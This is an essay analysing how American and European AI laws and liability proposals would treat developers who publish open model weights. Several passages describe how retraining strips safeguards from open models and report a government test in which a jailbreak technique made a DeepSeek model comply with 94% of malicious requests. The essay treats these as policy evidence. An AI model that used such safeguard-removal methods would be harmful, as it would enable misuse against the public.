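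This reply is weaker for a new company trying to reach the frontier. Suppose it has raised $500 million and spends $100 million training its first large model. A compliance bill of $5 million would add only 5% to the cost of the run, so paying for chips would remain a much bigger obstacle. Waiting for a permit would hurt the company more than the compliance bill. An established company can keep selling its existing models while officials review the next one, but a new company has nothing to sell in the meantime. It also has no track record, which would have counted against it under the Center for AI Policy's scoring system.

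SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid most of this problem. Neither makes developers wait for approval, and their revenue tests exempt newcomers from the heaviest duties until they have substantial sales. The objection that regulation shuts out rivals is therefore weak when applied to the laws that states have passed, though it is a serious objection to a discretionary licence.

A licence would also affect start-ups that never train a model. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue passed on $20 million a year in compliance costs, its prices would rise by 0.2%, and a start-up that spends $500,000 a year on its models would pay $1,000 more a year. If the licence also kept newcomers out, having one fewer supplier to choose from could easily cost the start-up more than that.

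## What the rules would mean for developers who publish model weights

A start-up that worries about losing its supplier can download an open-weight model and keep it. Anthropic's customers abruptly lost access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026, but nobody else could have switched off a model running on a customer's own server. That permanence is a large part of the appeal of open models, but it also makes them hard to fit into a licence or a duty of care.

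In the hospital ransomware case, a developer that hosted the model could have seen the man's requests, blocked them and closed his account. It could also have withdrawn the model if many people were abusing it. If the man had instead downloaded the weights and run them on a rented computer, the developer would not have known he was using the model.

A later fix might not have reached him either. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that a developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and that criminals have a reason to keep the old one. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which can remove its safeguards. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can at least inspect the customer's data and test the result.

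### Which duties an open release can meet

The American and European texts set out much the same duties. A developer who publishes weights can meet most of the duties that apply before release but few that apply afterwards.

| Duty | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes | Yes, but the tests should cover what others could do by retraining the model |
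| Publish documentation and a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes | Only until release |
| Check who the customers are | Yes | Only at the first download |
| Monitor use and suspend users | Yes | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Only those the developer hears about |
| Correct a fault | Yes, for everyone at once | Only for people who install the update |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | The developer can stop offering it but cannot recall copies |
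| Keep safeguards working after modification | Largely, if the company controls fine-tuning | Not reliably |

A developer that checks who receives its model weights can still lose control of them quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online, where anyone could download them.

Published models may become harder to retrain for harmful uses. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from training data. Models trained this way resisted harmful retraining much better than models with ordinary safeguards, although they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The approach probably works better for biological threats than for hacking, because a model that has learned to write and repair software has learned much of what an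 attacker needs.

Developers have so little control over a model after publishing its weights that their main precaution is deciding whether to publish. Seger and colleagues recommend that developers first assess how someone might modify the model for harmful use. They also suggest releasing models in stages. For example, a company could host a model for six months, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

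### Would publication need permission?

The Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act came closest to a ban on publishing the most capable models, although it seems intended to avoid one. Section 8(k) directed officials to consider both the difficulty of removing a dangerous open model from the market and the benefits of transparent, collaborative development. They could not automatically refuse an application just because the model was open.

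Under the bill, an open model would have had to meet the same deployment criteria as any other model. Mowshowitz counted eight criteria and thought an open model would completely fail five, because its developer could not trace its use, keep it out of countries without adequate safety laws, prevent risky modifications, monitor it and shut it down, or show that it would stay aligned after retraining. He concluded that a serious reading of the bill made it illegal to publish the weights of a "high-concern" model, though a developer might still share its code or data.

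The bill's permit requirement for holding weights would have been an even greater obstacle. Everyone who possessed a high-concern model's weights would have needed a permit, so a developer that posted them online would have been giving them to thousands of people without one. Even if an official had approved the release, the downloaders would still have needed permits unless they were exempt.

S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, defined "deploy" to include releasing an open-source model, so the bill required a developer to test the model and notify the government before publishing it, just as it did before selling access. The bill did not specify whether the test should cover a version without safeguards. If the test covered only the version the developer planned to publish, a model that refused every dangerous request might pass, and someone could then remove the refusals.

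The FRONTIER Act would allow open release without prior approval. Under the July 2026 U.S. House of Representatives text, releasing the weights of an existing model is a "substantial modification" if the release requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, the developer would have to publish a new report on the model by the day it released the weights. The bill's cybersecurity duty covers only "nonpublic" weights, so publishing weights would not in itself violate that duty.

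The act's emergency orders would do little about copies people had already downloaded. An order would be most useful in the days or weeks before publication, when officials may not yet know of a danger.

### Europe's partial exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies building on the models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

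To qualify as open source under the EU's rules, the provider must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or require large users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama does not qualify, although many people call it open source.

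Models with systemic risk get no relief under any licence. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights has the same duties as one that keeps its weights private. The exemption for open-source AI systems also excludes high-risk uses, so the recruitment start-up would need a full conformity assessment even if its software were open source.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that these exemptions do little to encourage open development. They are right that the savings are modest, since a careful open developer would write much of the documentation anyway. But removing the exemption for the most capable models is sensible, because a free licence does not make a model less dangerous.

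They prefer the exemption in the EU's Product Liability Directive for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose a hobbyist publishes a free vision model, and a company builds it into a household robot that injures its owner. The owner can sue the robot company, but not the hobbyist, over a defect in the model. The company therefore has a reason to check the free software it profits from.

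This works less well when a criminal uses the free model directly, because there may be no company in between for the victim to sue. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. The directive's preamble treats software as commercial if the supplier charges a price, or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A court would have to decide whether promoting another product also makes a free model commercial.

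### Five years of responsibility

Under the Responsible Advanced AI Act, a developer could not escape civil liability by arguing that its model was open or that nobody had foreseen the model's misbehaviour. Mowshowitz considered the act's liability provisions about as aggressive as they could be.

A clause on open weights in the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm would make a frontier developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or a version derived from it causes within five years. If a company published a model in 2027 and terrorists used a modified copy to kill 200 people in 2031, the company would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

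The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), presents this clause as an extra responsibility. But the bill already makes frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, with no time limit and whether or not the harm was foreseeable. A court might therefore read the open-weight clause as a limit on that liability. A company that published its weights would then be free of the bill's strict liability after five years, while a company that hosted its model would remain liable for as long as the model could do harm. The drafters probably did not intend to favour publication.

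The Future of Life Institute's companion bill on product liability is stricter about modifications. A developer normally stops being the manufacturer if someone else substantially alters the model and the alteration causes the harm. This exception doesn't cover any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Developers know that people remove safeguards from open models, so they would usually remain responsible for those versions.

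That bill would also let a court consider whether the developer monitored the model, controlled access to it and could withdraw it. A developer that publishes its weights would do badly on all three. The bill would require developers to keep records, but an open developer has no logs of what users did on their own computers. A judge would have to decide whether to blame the developer for lacking records it could never have collected.

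### Why "no warranty" does not stop a stranger from suing

Most open-source licences provide software "as is", without warranty, and disclaim its authors' liability for damage. A developer might hope these terms would protect it from the stroke patient's claim.

A disclaimer of liability in a model's licence would not stop a third party from suing the developer, because the licence binds only the developer and the person who accepts its terms. If someone downloads a model and uses it to write ransomware that harms a hospital patient, the patient never agreed to the licence and so has not waived any claim. American courts have recognised since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) that a careless manufacturer can owe a duty to people with whom it has no contract.

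A licence clause that excludes the developer's liability might prevent a user, such as a business that lost data because a free model failed, from recovering its losses. Courts are much less willing to enforce such clauses when someone suffers a physical injury. English law does not let a business exclude its liability for negligently causing death or injury, and the EU's Product Liability Directive gives no effect to any contract term that limits a victim's rights under it.

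A licence term banning criminal use would not help the patient much either. If the developer could find the man, it could sue him for breaking the licence, but the patient would still get no compensation.

She would have other difficulties in suing a developer that had published its model's weights. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the activities that American product liability law may not cover, because that law mainly concerns commercial distribution. The developer could not have monitored the man after release, so to prove negligence she would have to show that publishing this particular model was careless. The developer might reply that he would have downloaded a rival's model instead, or that his crime was an intervening cause.

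### Hobbyists, universities, hosting sites and large companies

Hobbyists who fine-tune a published model and share the result are exempt from most of these rules. They do not count as model providers under the EU's one-third threshold, the Product Liability Directive exempts them if they act outside a commercial activity, and the catastrophic-harm bill does not apply to them. S. 5616 would have covered them if the model was above its compute threshold.

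The Future of Life Institute's product bill might also cover someone who spent $200 on fine-tuning a model. The institute's catastrophic-harm bill defines a frontier developer as someone who has used more than 10^26 operations *and* develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The product bill uses "or", so meeting either condition is apparently enough, and its definition of a frontier model has no computing threshold.

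A university that trains its own research model will almost always stay below the American thresholds. In Europe, it may still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary if the model exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The catastrophic-harm bill exempts accredited universities. Nobel and colleagues would place liability on organisations rather than individual contributors, because a student who fixes one bug in a shared project cannot know how people will use the whole model.

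A hosting site such as Hugging Face stores far more models uploaded by other people than it could test. S. 5616 banned anyone from deploying a prohibited model, but defined deployment as something that a *developer* does. A site that had not helped to develop a prohibited model could therefore apparently have gone on offering copies of it.

The institute's two bills conflict on whether hosts are liable. The catastrophic-harm bill exempts hosts and distributors, while the product bill treats hosting in the course of business as distribution and can make the host jointly liable. An American host would probably argue that Section 230 protects it because someone else supplied the model. That argument is stronger than a chatbot developer's, though courts have not settled whether model weights count as "information" under that law. Requiring hosts to remove a model after an official order would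 be more practical than making them judge every upload.

A large company that publishes a frontier model can afford to test it thoroughly, and its choices affect far more people. It may also decide not to publish. No licensing law required Meta to hold back its models, but it delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep later ones closed, citing "novel safety concerns", according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

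### How much risk does an open model add?

Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that openness had usually been good for software, but that some future AI models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Many volunteers can find and fix bugs in ordinary software, but faults in AI models are harder to fix, and attackers can adapt an open model to their own purposes. Seger and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms.

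*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers should measure "marginal risk", meaning how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison properly. The evidence was strongest for fake sexual images, which people were already making with open image generators.

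In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* notes that the agency did not rule out restricting some models later.

OpenAI ran a more direct test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to perform as well as possible on biological and hacking tasks, to imitate what a determined attacker might do. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months earlier and rated below its threshold for high risk. It seemed at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. This was good evidence that publishing gpt-oss would not greatly increase the danger, but mainly because the model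 was behind the frontier.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The DeepSeek models were also less capable, which limited the harm they could do.

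That August, AI Frontiers argued that even the best models gave criminals "only negligible advantages". That is no longer a safe assumption about hacking, because closed models can now find thousands of software flaws and break into well-defended test networks. Epoch AI's average gap of four months between closed and open models suggests that open models could soon do the same. However, that figure covers general ability, and open models may be further behind in hacking. Jack Clark's forecast for Chinese open models was slower, at a year and a half.

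If the best models stay closed for even a few months, software companies can use them to find and fix flaws before criminals have an unrestricted equivalent. How much this helps depends on how quickly companies release the fixes and customers install them.

### What to compare a new model with

Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as added risk. S. 5616 measured it against what a person could do without any covered frontier model. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Under either text, a developer could not defend an open release by showing that a rival's published frontier model was just as dangerous.

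This seems harsh, because blocking the second of two equally dangerous models does little good when anyone can download the first. But if a regulator compares each model only with the previous one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose that novices complete 20% of the steps in a test exercise on handling a pathogen, and that each of six successive open models adds five percentage points. Novices would end up completing 50%. A regulator could deal with both problems by measuring the total increase as well as the increase from the latest model, and by being strictest with the first model to provide a new dangerous ability.

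### Should open developers get special treatment?

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2026) argues that openness should not affect liability at all. He compares an open-source exception to charitable immunity, a rule that protected charities from lawsuits until most American courts abandoned or restricted it in the twentieth century. A hospital that treats the poor for free must still take care not to injure them, and Choi thinks a company that gives away a model should have to take care too.

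In another article, Choi compares donated code with gifts of contaminated food and blood. The common law gave such donors no special protection, though legislatures later added limited safe harbours. For example, a 1996 federal law protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. A similar rule for AI could protect a hobbyist who shares a model in good faith, but not a company that publishes one after its own tests show that the model can help build a weapon. The comparison is imperfect because bad food usually harms the person who accepts it, whereas a criminal may use a free model to harm someone else.

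Nobel and colleagues want "equitable treatment", under which open developers would face no stricter standard than closed ones. They would also let legislatures go further and encourage openness. Their principle sounds close to Choi's, but its effect depends on what the law requires. A law that required every developer to monitor its users would apply the same rule to everyone, but open developers would automatically break it. If the law required reasonable care instead, a court could ask whether publishing a particular model was reasonable. It usually would be for a weak model, but probably not for one that gives expert help with bioweapons.

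They also propose that companies using open models have a "duty to inquire" that grows with the risk. A clinic that ignored a published warning about a model's mistakes could be negligent. This would help when a user is careless but would make no difference to a criminal.

Supporters of strict rules disagree about how much to ask of developers. Tech Policy Press published an article opposing any exemption for open models, which it described as "unsecured" to emphasise the lack of control. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute wanted open models to be tested in secure environments and developers to have a legal duty to take all reasonable measures against harmful retraining. No measure yet reliably prevents such retraining, so a court might find that a developer had done enough by trying, or that the only reasonable measure was not to publish the weights.

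The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, objected that New York's RAISE Act could make developers liable for other people's actions under a subjective standard of "unreasonable risk". Legislators later dropped the bill's ban on risky releases, which resolved much of this complaint.

The best argument for open release is that the alternatives leave a few companies in control. Outsiders can examine an open model for hidden faults without asking its developer. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and specialists can adapt it to a local language or a rare disease. AI Frontiers counted over 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025. Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers controlled access instead, which would preserve some research benefits. But the developer could still choose which researchers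 to admit, and controlled access would do little for a start-up that doesn't want to depend on a supplier.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that developers have models tested by outsiders before release, give the results to government and explain in writing their decision to publish. Developers who publish weights can do all of this. The two sides disagree over who decides whether to publish a model that tests badly. AI Frontiers would allow restrictions only with strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce, whereas Seger and colleagues would keep some models closed until developers could show that publishing them was safe enough. Because publication is irreversible, the case for caution is stronger for the first model with a new and dangerous ability than for one that merely matches existing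 open models.

### Models from beyond the law's reach

Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so strict American or European rules might restrain domestic developers without keeping dangerous weights off the internet. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reports that open Chinese models accounted for up to 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025, and that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times by January 2026. The firm invests in AI companies and wants more support for American open models. Its usage figure also comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service popular with programmers who switch between models, so it probably overstates the share among ordinary users.

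S. 5616 would have covered a foreign model if people in the United States could use it, as they can with almost any model on a public website. But DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 with about a thirtieth of the computing power that the bill set as its threshold. Even if a model exceeded the threshold, US officials could not easily collect a fine of $1 million a day from a company in Hangzhou with no American assets. The stroke patient would have similar trouble collecting damages, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments.

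The FRONTIER Act might make it harder for federal officials to force an American website to remove a model's weights if a Chinese company ignored an emergency order. These orders restrict what a *developer* does with a model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, and officials could not restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. They could still try other grounds, such as the general threat from a foreign adversary's technology.

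Hosted services are easier to block than published weights. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data through its chatbot, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights of DeepSeek's models stayed available on other websites.

Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban that month in a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI. Read literally, the bill could make it a crime to download a DeepSeek model. It would be hard to enforce against individuals, and it would also stop American researchers from examining the models for faults. Export controls are also poorly suited to open models. Nobel and colleagues observe that a published file is immediately available worldwide, so a government could control its export only by banning its publication at home.

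The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which a House subcommittee approved on 1 September 2026, aims instead to help American models compete with Chinese ones. The Commerce Department would promote American open models and publish assessments of those from foreign adversaries, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a press release from the congressman's office. The assessments would cover safeguards against misuse and any help the models give with weapons. They might persuade businesses to choose safer models, but criminals could use them to find the least safe ones.

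Governments have more influence over the computers that run the largest models. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so even a version of the model compressed to 500 gigabytes would need 16 cards. Most people would therefore rent the hardware or pay a company to host the model. A hosting company in America or Europe can check customers, monitor use and close accounts, whoever developed the model. The customer checks in S. 5616 covered only foreign customers, though. Any such checks would also miss criminals who rent computers in other countries or use a model small enough to run at home.
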